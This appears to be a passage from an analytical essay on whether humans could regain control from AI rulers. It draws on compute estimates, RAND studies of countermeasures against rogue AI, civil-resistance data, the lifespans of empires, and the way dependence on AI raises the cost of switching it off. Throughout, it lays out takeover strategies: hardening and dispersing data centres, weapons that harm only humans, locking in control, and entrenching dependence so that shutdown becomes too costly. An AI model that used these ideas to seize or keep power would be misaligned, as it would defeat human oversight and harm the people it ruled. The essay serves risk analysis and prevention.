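Estimates from current hardware are similar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run ten copies on the same assumption, so all these chips together could run about 150 million. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* is based on memory instead of speed. The memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they use leading models, or billions if they use efficient open models.

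An AI can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a full-time employee. The 33 to 171 million agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time workers. The world has about five billion people of working age, at least seven times as many. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. If that pace continued, the AIs would catch up in two to four years.

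These figures count agents that can't yet do everything a person can. When Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about seven million digital workers, it counted only work on tasks AI could already do. Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Epoch's researchers suggest that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers, and an army's general staff might have the same trouble.

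Speed could make up for some of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects future models to take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the physical world may limit them. Fast thinking helps a great deal with hacking and planning, but it doesn't speed up physical tasks such as driving a truck across a bridge.

To hold a city, the AIs would need robots in its streets. One armed robot for every hundred people would mean 80 million worldwide, many times the number of industrial robots in use today. The AIs might manage with fewer if they controlled the food and electricity, but a shortage of robots would probably limit them long before a shortage of AIs did.

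### Losses and replacements

A soldier takes about eighteen years to raise, and everything he has learned is lost when he dies. An AI whose robot is destroyed can continue in another one or be restored from a backup, so an AI army could keep fighting after losses that would defeat a human one.

The hardware that AI runs on is hard to replace. The largest data centres take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and that is in peacetime with the chip factories running. If people destroyed the factories, the AI population would shrink as its chips wore out, while humans could still reproduce. If one chip in ten failed each year and rebuilding the supply chain took ten years, about a third of the chips would still work at the end. If one in five failed each year, about a tenth would.

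AIs are also easier to find. Epoch AI found that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and its database of 86 sites covers an estimated 44% of the total. All AI computing together draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. A hidden copy of a model's weights could survive almost anywhere, but it can't do anything until someone runs it on suitable chips.

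An AI regime that expected a revolt would make its computers harder to attack, perhaps by spreading them over thousands of smaller sites and putting some underground. This would be more expensive and less efficient, but a regime that owned the world's factories would have the resources to do it.

Unlike machines, people need food and clean water, and they catch diseases. An AI regime could therefore use weapons that harm people without harming its own side, whereas most weapons that disable computers also damage things people need. Killing everyone would still be difficult. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in so many places and conditions that even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically wipe them out. But scattered survivors would not amount to a fighting force, and a regime that only wanted to stay in power could leave them alone.

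### Coordination

Millions of copies of one model could share what each sees and switch to a new plan within minutes. Rebels would have to recruit one another in secret, probably while AIs ran the phone networks and read the messages. They couldn't safely ask an AI for help, since it might side with the regime.

Governments might hesitate even before a takeover. In a 2025 exercise from the *Infinite Potential* series, run by the American research institute RAND, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to find out who was behind the attack, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. People living openly under AI rule would know who was in control, but if the AIs governed through human figureheads, people might not know, and some would then fight for the wrong side without realizing it.

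The AIs' advantage in coordination would shrink if they split into factions, and people could wait to revolt until the factions were at war. But such a war might destroy the places where people live.

### What the most drastic options would cost

People might hope to disable AIs everywhere with a single action. Vermeer (2025) examined three such options for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could in principle take alone and at short notice.

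The most violent option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Nobody can know how well this would work without trying it, and ordinary buildings would partly shield many computers. The pulses could also cripple power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer warns that this option would be extremely counterproductive if the AI recovered from backups after people had wrecked the equipment they needed to fight it.

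Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate, but would severely disrupt essential services. The shutdown would probably also be incomplete, because the internet has many alternative routes. The third option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt for the rogue one. This would do less damage to bystanders, but it is speculative, and the programs might themselves get out of control.

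Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. His study doesn't show that people would lose such a war. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and he assumed an AI that could survive without human maintainers, which is the hardest case for people. But he also assumed that the US government still controlled its weapons and networks, which favours the human side. People under established AI rule would probably no longer control the arsenal, so they would have lost the nuclear option.

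### Soldiers who change sides

Rebels have often faced armies they could not defeat, and sometimes won anyway because the soldiers stopped obeying orders. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a regime, drive out an occupier or secede. Violent campaigns succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 53% for nonviolent ones.

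When regimes used violence against a campaign, large-scale defections by the security forces were associated with a more than fourfold increase in the chance of success relative to failure. For nonviolent campaigns alone the increase was about 46-fold, though a sample of 94 campaigns is too small to estimate so large an effect precisely. For violent campaigns, which give soldiers a reason to stay with the regime by shooting at them, the effect was not statistically significant.

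The people a regime depends on can defect in several ways. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) gives the example of Serbia in 2000, where security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners came out in favour of the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan in 2019, important organisations stopped cooperating with the government.

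The statistics are weaker evidence than they look. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data don't track the order of events, so soldiers may sometimes have changed sides because the regime was already falling. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the later book-length study and found misreported results and conclusions that changed with reasonable changes to the statistical model. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables for the book in April 2026 and published a defence of the evidence in August. This dispute matters less here because it is mainly about whether nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones, and an army that obeys every order makes both less likely to succeed.

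Some campaigns won without the army's help. Large-scale defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. If every campaign that won with these defections would have lost without them, the success rate would have been about 25% instead of 53% for nonviolent campaigns, and 18% instead of 26% for violent ones. Revolts against machines that never defect therefore seem harder, but far from hopeless.

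But AI rule would also remove most of the other routes to success. Stephan and Chenoweth note that in many of Europe's 1989 revolutions, civilians and bureaucrats may have switched sides where soldiers did not, but an AI regime would have few human bureaucrats. Violent campaigns were nearly three times as likely to succeed, relative to failing, when a foreign state supported them, although this result was only weakly significant. If AIs ruled everywhere, the only possible foreign sponsor would be another AI faction.

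Public outrage would probably also be less effective against an AI regime than against a human government. A government that shoots unarmed protesters may lose the support of its own officials, voters and allies, but an AI regime has to worry about this only if it needs people's goodwill. When it loses robots, no grieving families press it to stop fighting, so a long guerrilla war with heavy losses might not wear it down as such wars have worn down democracies.

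Human governments have already become harder to overthrow. Chenoweth finds that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth mainly blames the movements, which have become smaller and rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. The average nonviolent campaign at its peak involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% in the 2010s. Another possible reason, listed in Peace Science Digest, is that governments have become better at keeping their security forces from defecting. Replacing those forces with robots would prevent defections more thoroughly.

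### Whether machines would never defect

AI soldiers would have no relatives among the protesters, but they could still refuse orders. AIs that learned in training not to harm people might be willing to run a country against its people's wishes but unwilling to fire on them. Rebels might not find this out until they marched. Hackers could also get some of the machines to switch sides, or the machines' goals could change over time.

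Identical AI copies would be more likely than people to all obey an order or all refuse it. Suppose a regime sends out a thousand units, each with a 10% chance of refusing to shoot. If the units are human and decide independently, about a hundred refuse, and others who see them may follow. If they are identical copies facing the same situation, there might be a 10% chance that all of them refuse and a 90% chance that none does. The public would usually see no refusals, but if the machines did refuse, the regime could lose its whole army at once.

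A regime that noticed the danger could retrain its machines or use a mix of models. It could also test the machines in simulated uprisings beforehand, more thoroughly than any human commander can test troops.

Rebels could try to persuade the AIs. Stephan and Chenoweth say that a movement may have less influence on opponents who are socially, culturally and linguistically distant from it. Their case study of East Timor shows one way to overcome this. By 1980, Indonesia had destroyed the armed resistance, and nearly a third of East Timor's population had died. Activists later took their cause to Indonesian students, intellectuals and opposition leaders, who had their own reasons to want Indonesia's dictator gone. After he fell, his successor allowed a referendum, and the East Timorese chose independence. People under AI rule could look for similar allies among AIs that disliked the regime,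 but the distance would be greater than between any two human peoples, and a regime made up of copies of one AI might have no internal opposition.

### Whether an AI economy could run without people

The strongest reason to expect people to win is that the AIs may need them. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. These depend on mines, refineries, ports and some of the most complicated factories ever built, many of which have few substitutes. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of chips. Even a regime that controlled every country would depend on the same few factories until it built more. If people do an essential part of this work, they can stop the machines without fighting, by staying at home or doing the work badly.

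A strike would give humans the most power if the AIs needed many workers, or a few who were very hard to replace. If the AI economy needed a billion human workers, or one in five people of working age, a strike that 90% of people joined would shut much of it down. If it needed only ten million, or one in five hundred, even a strike that 99% joined would leave fifty million people for the AIs to hire. The AIs could pay them generously, or feed their families when others went hungry. Ten thousand engineers who alone understood a vital machine could be more dangerous to the regime than a billion labourers, but if the AIs could learn any job as well as a capable person, they could eventually replace the engineers too.

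The open question is whether the AIs could build enough robots to do all this work without people, and whether the robots could maintain themselves.

Whether robots could maintain their numbers without human help depends on how much labour it takes to make one. In a simple model, robots last ten years, so a tenth of them wear out each year, and repairs take up a fifth of all robot labour. The rest goes into making new robots. If making one takes eight years of robot labour, including the work of mining, generating power and making chips, the robots can make just enough to replace those that wear out. If it takes more, their number shrinks unless humans help. If it takes four years, the robot population can grow by 10% a year, and if it takes one year, by 70%.

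In this model, sabotage is much more effective when robots are hard to make. If a robot takes four years of labour to build, people could stop the growth by destroying another 10% of the robots each year, but if it takes one year, they would have to destroy another 70%. The model assumes that the robots only build and repair, so an economy that also had to fight and serve other purposes would be easier to stop. It also assumes that every part can be replaced, and the result would change completely if the robots needed even one material that only a human-held mine could supply.

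A machine economy would probably start in the first condition and move towards the second. Early robots would break often and need people for awkward repairs. Later ones could be simpler to make and designed with parts that other robots could install. Without superintelligence this might take decades, but it seems to require only ordinary engineering. The AIs would also have good reason to treat people well until the robots could manage without them, so fewer people might want to revolt during the years when a revolt was most likely to succeed.

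### When each side would win

People would have a good chance if they revolted while the AIs still depended on human workers, the AIs were divided or unsure whether to shoot, and the computers were in a fairly small number of places that people could reach or cut off. They might not need all three conditions. A strike in the mines and power stations could succeed even against a united regime with plenty of weapons, if people could hold out longer than the machines.

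The AIs would have the advantage once robots could make and repair other robots, chips came from many well-defended factories, and the machines guarding those factories reliably obeyed orders. It would then hardly matter that each AI was no smarter than a person, because the AIs would have the kind of superiority that a modern army has over equally intelligent but unarmed civilians, and they would no longer need human cooperation.

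People would need only one successful revolt to take back control. If each revolt had an 8% chance of success, the recent rate for violent revolutions against human governments, ten revolts would give people a 57% chance of winning at least once. But the AIs could reach lock-in escape velocity by using each victory to confiscate weapons and replace more of the striking workers, which would make later revolts less likely to succeed. If every failed revolt halved the next one's chance of success, people would have only about a 15% chance of ever winning, however many times they tried.

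## What the end of past empires and systems of domination shows

For most of recorded history, people have lived under rulers they did not choose, who were no smarter than they were. The Roman Empire fell, Hitler's Reich lasted twelve years, and Europe's colonial empires broke up within living memory. If rulers of human ability always lose power eventually, we should expect AIs of human ability to lose it too.

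This argument could fail because a regime can end without its subjects getting any power back, or because an AI regime might be safe from whatever ended past regimes.

### How long empires last

Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, and an empire's age did not help predict how soon it would fall. This implies that an empire had about a 0.45% chance of falling each year (1 divided by 220). At that rate, half of all empires would fall within about 150 years, and about one in a hundred would last 1,000 years.

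Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires and found that they lasted 298 years on average, which implies about a 0.34% chance of ending each year. At that rate, about six of the 168 would last a thousand years, and five did. Probably none would last two thousand years, but Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India both lasted about that long.

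If people regained control from AIs at 0.34% a year, only about one loss of control in 20 million would last 5,000 years. The data on empires also show no sign of lock-in escape velocity, since old empires were no safer than young ones and may have been less safe. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) analysed hundreds of premodern states the way medical researchers study human survival. Resilience reports that a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that whether they bring a state down depends on its internal condition.

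These averages depend heavily on what counts as the end of an empire. Arbesman's table lists the Byzantine Empire as lasting 350 years, although it survived in Constantinople until 1453. In Ciliberti's data, each Chinese dynasty is a separate empire. In a stricter version of the data behind the study of ageing states, CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, counts a state as ended only if it loses sovereignty for more than 25 years.

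The samples are also too small to rule out rare exceptions. If one regime in a hundred could last forever, a random sample of 168 would still have an 18% chance of containing none, and a sample of 41 would have a 66% chance.

### What people gain when an empire ends

Between 221 BCE and 1911 CE, half of all Chinese emperors lost the throne within ten years, by death or otherwise. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that this rate stayed the same for more than two thousand years. For farmers, though, the end of a reign usually meant another emperor. Similarly, 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently, according to a study cited in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, but their deaths did not give ordinary Romans or conquered peoples control of the empire.

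When a whole empire ends, a stronger neighbour may take it over. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* presents a computer model of states in Europe, Asia and North Africa. About 30% of the simulated states collapsed from within, and other states annexed the rest. If the same was true of real empires, their subjects had a chance to escape imperial rule much less often than empires' average lifespans suggest.

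| What ends | Chance per year | Half have ended after |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese emperor's reign | 6.7% | 10 years |
| An empire, in Arbesman's data | 0.45% | about 150 years |
| An empire, in Ciliberti's data | 0.34% | about 210 years |
| An empire, through internal collapse, if this accounts for 30% of endings | 0.10% to 0.14% | 500 to 700 years |

Even when an empire collapses from within, its subjects might only exchange a distant emperor for a local warlord. People under AI rule could therefore regain control far less often than AI regimes fall.

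### Haiti, Japan and the end of the colonial empires

In 1791, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose against the planters. They outnumbered the white population by more than ten to one, and the sugar plantations could not run without them. France was in the middle of its own revolution, and Britain and Spain both tried to seize the colony. In 1793, French officials who badly needed soldiers abolished slavery there. The next year, the rebel commander Toussaint Louverture left the Spanish side and joined the French.

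Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to retake the colony and revoke the freedom France had granted, but by then the former slaves had an army of their own. Yellow fever killed much of the French force, a new war with Britain cut off its supplies, and Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804. The rebels had gained their freedom partly because rival empires wanted their help, much as AI factions at war might want human help.

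Japan never became a colony, but it lost some control over its own affairs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention that it had almost completely given up guns during its long isolation. An American fleet arrived in 1853, and within five years Japan had signed treaties that exempted foreigners from its courts and limited its tariffs. After a change of government in 1868, it hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and built a modern army and navy. It defeated Russia in 1905 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

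Japan caught up so quickly partly because it still had its own government and taxes, and because several countries competed to sell it ships and machinery. People under AI rule might have neither advantage. If a single AI regime owned every advanced factory, it could refuse to sell them anything useful in a war.

In 1945, about 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in colonies or other dependent territories. Most of these territories became independent over the next thirty years. The Second World War had weakened Britain, France and the Netherlands, and Japan had driven the Europeans out of much of South-East Asia. The United States and the Soviet Union both had reasons to want the old empires gone. Colonial governments also depended on the people they ruled. In British India, about a thousand senior civil servants relied on vast numbers of Indian clerks, police and soldiers,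 and in 1946 thousands of Indian sailors mutinied.

These events did not happen at a steady yearly rate. If 50 colonies each had a separate 0.34% chance of becoming independent every year, one would become independent about every six years. But in 1960 alone, 17 African countries became independent. The colonies gained their freedom together because the same few events had weakened all their rulers. People under a worldwide AI regime might likewise have no real opportunity to regain control for centuries, then have several in a decade after a war between AI factions.

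### Where rulers did not need the labour of the ruled

Indigenous peoples in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States have won back some land and some self-government, but not control of these countries. The settlers who took control were no more intelligent than the people they took it from. So a group can dominate others for centuries without being more intelligent, and something other than intelligence must explain why some dominated groups regained control and others did not.

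One possible explanation is that domination lasts longer when rulers don't need the labour of the people they rule. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson) distinguishes two extremes of European colonisation. In "extractive states" such as the Belgian Congo, the main aim was to move as much wealth as possible to the coloniser. In Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, large numbers of Europeans settled and set up institutions like those at home. A 2003 article by Acemoglu for the IMF also counts slave plantations in the Caribbean and forced-labour mines in Central America as extractive.

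Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that disease largely decided where Europeans settled. In 1792 and 1793, for example, 72% of the Sierra Leone Company's European settlers died in their first year. *Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) adds that colonies relatively rich in 1500, judging by their towns and population density, are relatively poor today. The three economists think Europeans had more reason to set up extractive institutions where there were many people to tax or force to work.

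Both papers try to explain why some countries are richer than others, but their two groups of colonies also allow a rough comparison of how long domination lasts. The Congo became independent in 1960, and most of the Caribbean plantation colonies are now independent too, while none of the four settler countries has returned to indigenous control. We would expect this if domination is harder to maintain when rulers need the labour of the people they rule. A mine owner has to keep miners alive and bring them together in one place, where they can strike or revolt. Settlers who want land and bring their own workers can drive the inhabitants away.

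Relative population size could also explain this pattern. Disease, violence and immigration left indigenous peoples a minority in all four settler countries, whereas Africans remained a large majority in the Congo. Separating the two explanations requires cases in which only one of the conditions held.

| | The ruled were a majority | The ruled were a minority |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers needed their labour | Haiti, India, the Congo, Algeria and South Africa: they gained control | Enslaved people in the United States: they gained freedom but not control of the country |
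| Rulers could do without their labour | No clear case | Indigenous peoples in the four settler countries: they have not regained control |

Enslaved Americans produced one of the country's most valuable exports, but this did not give them power over the government, even after slavery ended. Being needed doesn't seem to be enough to gain political power. The presence of settlers doesn't guarantee that domination will last, either. About a million Europeans lived in Algeria, but they made up only around a tenth of the population and relied on Algerian labour, and most left when the country became independent in 1962.

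There is no clear historical case of a majority whose labour its rulers did not need. Eight billion humans living under AI rule would be such a majority if robots did all the work. Humans might not stay a majority for long. Settlers needed generations of births and immigration to outnumber the people they had conquered, but AIs could outnumber humans by building more computers, without killing anyone.

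The evidence on settlement is also disputed. The colonies would come close to a natural experiment if disease alone had decided where Europeans settled. David Albouy, in a critique also called *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, found that 36 of the 64 countries in the original sample had been given death rates from other countries, usually on mistaken or conflicting evidence. Once he dealt with this and other problems, the link between settlers' death rates and later institutions was no longer robust. More accurate death rates would still not separate the effect of labour from the effect of numbers, because Europeans settled most heavily where indigenous populations had collapsed.

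Domination in the settler countries is also too recent to call permanent. Lasting English settlement in what is now the United States began in 1607, French settlement in Quebec in 1608, and British settlement in Australia in 1788. New Zealand became a British colony in 1840. These four cases have lasted 315 years on average, hardly longer than the average empire. If each had a 0.34% chance of ending every year, the chance that all four would last until now would be only about 1.5%, which suggests that the true rate is lower. However, this evidence is weakened by the four countries' closely linked histories and by the fact that anyone looking for lasting domination would choose these cases.

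### Whether the old causes would weaken AI rule

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and internal rebellion as things that have brought governments down. They don't claim the list is complete, but they use it to argue that the instability of past governments is weak evidence that future ones must also be unstable, since AI could remove much of what caused that instability.

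Other countries can end a regime by invading it, as Spain did to the roughly century-old Aztec Empire, or weaken it by example. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Soviet officials lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime that governed the whole world would have no neighbours to invade it or show its subjects a better life. If AIs ruled only some countries, human governments elsewhere could still arm rebels, take in refugees and show that people can run a modern country. Rival AI regimes would be less useful to people, since one might conquer another and keep everything for itself.

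Caplan considers a world government the greatest political danger for this reason. On Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand or more. An ordinary empire that already exists has only about a 1% to 3% chance of lasting that long, so he evidently expects a world government to be much more durable.

Dictatorships have often weakened after their rulers died, but AIs in power would not die of old age. In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005), Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. He concludes that "succession is the key to longevity". A regime has to find successors who share its beliefs, but if it shields them from the outside world, it falls behind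 its rivals. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary*, he adds that revolutions bring the most ruthless believers to power, and that there is little hope of improvement until that founding generation has died.

Anders Sandberg, whom Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, thinks ageing matters much less. He used data on political leaders to model a world in which authoritarian rulers didn't age. On average, they stayed in power only four years longer than the roughly 12 years they do today. Few dictators become too old to rule, because ambitious people around them remove most of them first.

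The two men also disagree about Stalin. Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that an unageing Stalin would still have ruled Russia in 2018, 65 years after his death. That implies about a 0.3% chance of losing power each year. In Sandberg's model, the average ruler lasts 16 years. If Stalin had faced the same risk as that ruler every year, his chance of still ruling in 2018 would have been under 2%.

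Stalin was not an average ruler, though. In Sandberg's data, new dictators face a high risk of losing power. The risk drops as they get rid of their rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because they age. Most rulers fall too early for an end to ageing to help them. The few who have already eliminated their rivals might gain much more than four years, and those are the rulers who matter for whether a regime could become permanent. Such rulers may be becoming more common. Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, and one explanation he considers is that they have become better at holding on to power.

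If Sandberg is right about why dictators fall, the loyalty of AI rulers to one another matters more than their lifespan. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin making digital copies of himself and giving them every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsiders interfered. But Stalin did not like to share power, and his copies might be unwilling to share it with one another.

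AIs that wanted to replace themselves with better models would have a succession problem too, since a new model might not share their goals. Human dictators often avoid naming an heir for a similar reason.

New technology can favour new values or new groups. For example, sixteenth-century Protestants could buy printing presses, which helped Protestantism to spread. Without superintelligence, disruptive inventions would probably keep coming for longer, but they would help people only if people could get hold of them, and people under AI rule might have no access to an advanced chip factory.

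Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that any invention would let a powerless group overpower a dominant coalition that could make as many loyal AIs as it wanted. A cheap weapon that could destroy data centres from a garage would seriously test that view. A worldwide regime could ban research into such weapons, much as isolated Japan almost eliminated guns, but a regime with rivals would find it harder to give up weapons that the others were developing.

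Internal rebellion can take two forms. Supporters that a government can't do without, such as its army, may turn against it or stand aside, or a revolt may be strong enough to win even if they stay loyal. Reliable AI soldiers and officials would remove the first danger, and a large enough advantage in weapons would remove the second, but AIs could still rebel. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models a state as factions that each decide whether to accept their position or revolt. In the model, a little discontent usually does no harm, but it can trigger a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. The state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. If this also holds for AI factions, an AI government could look secure until shortly before it fell. Whether people gained anything from its fall would depend on whether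 the rebels needed them.

An AI regime might be safer than past governments on all four counts and still not last forever. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four causes accounted for a quarter of ancient empires' 0.45% yearly risk of falling. A regime that eliminated three of them would still have about a 0.11% chance of falling each year, and half of such regimes would fall within about 600 years. A regime would have to eliminate 99.98% of the original risk to bring it down to one in a million a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, no totalitarian state has come close to the dominance it would need to be stable.

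### Conquest by near-equals

In an essay on the EA Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo describes three conquests by small groups of Europeans. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had conquered the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in less than a decade, usually with about a thousand men, although some of his enemies had more cannon.

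Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to somewhat better technology and more experience of conquest. They were also very good at finding allies. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, whose peoples the Spanish later betrayed. Kokotajlo infers that an AI only slightly better than its opponents could take over much of the world.

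He denies that he picked his cases to fit his argument. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that the same period would contain a similar story, and found Afonso when he looked for one. That is better than choosing all three with hindsight, but a search for successful conquerors will still miss expeditions that failed. Others object that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. He replies that it played no part in Afonso's victories, and that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fought his way out of it.

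Disease may have helped Europeans more in keeping power than in taking it. Kokotajlo accepts that it later reduced native populations so much that they couldn't compete with European settlers. The Incas tried to reverse their defeat. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped, raised an army and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But he couldn't retake the capital, his followers lost heart, and within a few decades Spanish control was complete.

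The three conquests ended in different ways. Mexico became independent in 1821, after 300 years of Spanish rule, but the Aztec state didn't return, and people of Spanish descent held most of the power. The Dutch took the port of Malacca from Portugal in 1641, so its people went from one foreign ruler to another. Goa remained Portuguese for about 450 years, until the Indian army took it in 1961. Near-equals can evidently seize power with a small advantage and keep it for centuries. Nothing in these cases suggests that the same advantage would have kept them in power forever.

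In Mexico, the line between conquerors and conquered also blurred as they had children together, and most Mexicans today have ancestors on both sides. The Normans who conquered England in 1066 eventually became English in much the same way. Many systems of domination have faded like this, without a revolt or a foreign army. Domination by AIs could not end this way because people and AIs cannot have children together.

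## Dependence on AI-run systems and the cost of switching them off

Most rulers in these historical cases lived off the work of the people they ruled, but under AI rule, people could live off the work of the AIs. In the scenario of the firms and ministries, people might leave the AIs in charge because they rely on the AIs for food.

Dependence here means that people have the legal authority and physical access to switch an AI system off, but would suffer losses too severe to accept if they did. This differs from defeat, in which the AIs would keep people away from the switch.

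Dependence also differs from lost skill. Suppose AIs schedule a city's food deliveries so precisely that its shops and warehouses hold only ten days of food. If people switched the AIs off and needed sixty days to organise deliveries themselves, the city would go without food for fifty days, even if every retired dispatcher remembered the job. Lost skills would only lengthen that gap. If people spent the sixty days setting up their own deliveries before switching the AIs off, the city would not run out of food.

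### How dependence grows

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could become "irreversible entanglement". In this scenario, companies first use AI for emails and routine administration, because those that refuse fall behind. AI-run operations then move at a pace that only more AI can match, so companies hand over whole projects, then departments, then supply chains too large for any person to manage. Each decision looks sensible because it saves time or money, but eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse, and people no longer have the skills to take over.

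The paper compares dependence on AI-run systems to dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But people who can't do without electricity still decide how to generate it, who owns the grid and what the owner may charge. Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the grid kept running as coal was phased out, with the last coal power station closing in 2024. People who depend on a system lose control of it only if they also can't change how it works or replace it piece by piece. An AI-run economy might be harder to change than a grid, because AIs would also do the planning and engineering needed to replace it.

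Sienicki and Sienicki likewise ask whether delegation stays reversible in practice, since an organisation can keep a formal right to withdraw long after it has lost any workable alternative. To switch off a harmful AI process, people have to notice the problem, find the systems responsible, have the authority to act, isolate those systems, and keep essential services running in the meantime. An off switch covers only part of this. If several AI systems pass work to one another, stopping one may not stop the process. Sienicki and Sienicki don't think dependence has to go this far, because independent fallback systems, trained staff and rehearsed procedures can all make stopping less disruptive.

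### When switching off stops being worthwhile

Suppose switching off a country's AI systems today would cost 5 units, and leaving them in charge would do lasting harm worth 10 units. The cost grows by 20% a year as more of the economy relies on AI, while the harm grows by 10% a year.

| Years from now | Cost of switching off | Harm avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 4.9 |
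| 4 | 10.4 | 14.6 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 21.5 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 31.0 | 25.9 | −5.0 |

Switching the AIs off is clearly worthwhile at first, but no longer is after about eight years. The net gain from switching them off hardly changes during the first two years, so a government that delayed the decision would see little reason to regret it. By the tenth year, a government that left the AIs running would be right to do so, given these numbers.

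The result depends heavily on whose losses count. The people alive at the time would suffer the losses from switching off, while most of those who would benefit would not yet have been born. If giving more weight to later generations raised the value of the harm avoided by switching off from 10 to 100, switching off would remain worthwhile for about 34 years, though voters facing food shortages might disagree.

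Replacing the AIs gradually, one sector at a time, costs less than stopping them all at once. If it costs half as much, withdrawal stays worthwhile for about 16 years instead of eight, ignoring the harm done during the changeover. Each further halving of the cost adds another eight years, but the cost of withdrawal eventually exceeds the harm it would prevent because the cost grows faster.

Backups can slow that growth. If the country expanded its backups along with its AI systems, so that the cost of switching the systems off rose by only 10% a year, that cost would always be half the harm that switching them off avoided. Switching them off would then still be worthwhile after a delay, although the country would suffer more harm in the meantime.

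Backups are expensive, though, and seem wasteful in years when nobody uses them. They can also fail when needed. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery arrangements may depend on the very infrastructure they are supposed to replace. For example, a manual control room might rely on telephones that run through an AI-managed network. The surest way to find such a flaw is to run the service without AI for a day. Extra copies of the AI are no substitute for these backups because, although they make the service more reliable, they also make the AI harder to stop.

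*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that governments are unlikely to keep up this kind of spending. Rebuilding human expertise takes years of steady funding, which must compete each year with emergencies and with AI systems that bring quicker results. In the paper's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, only delay this to 25 to 35 years. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so the order of events is more informative than the dates. The paper proposes constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change, and suggests reserving some major decisions for people, though it acknowledges that both measures would be inefficient.

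### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

In 2026, the United States military had to remove an AI system it had come to rely on. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused these limits and in February designated the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was by then widely used in military and national security platforms. President Trump gave the military six months to phase it out.

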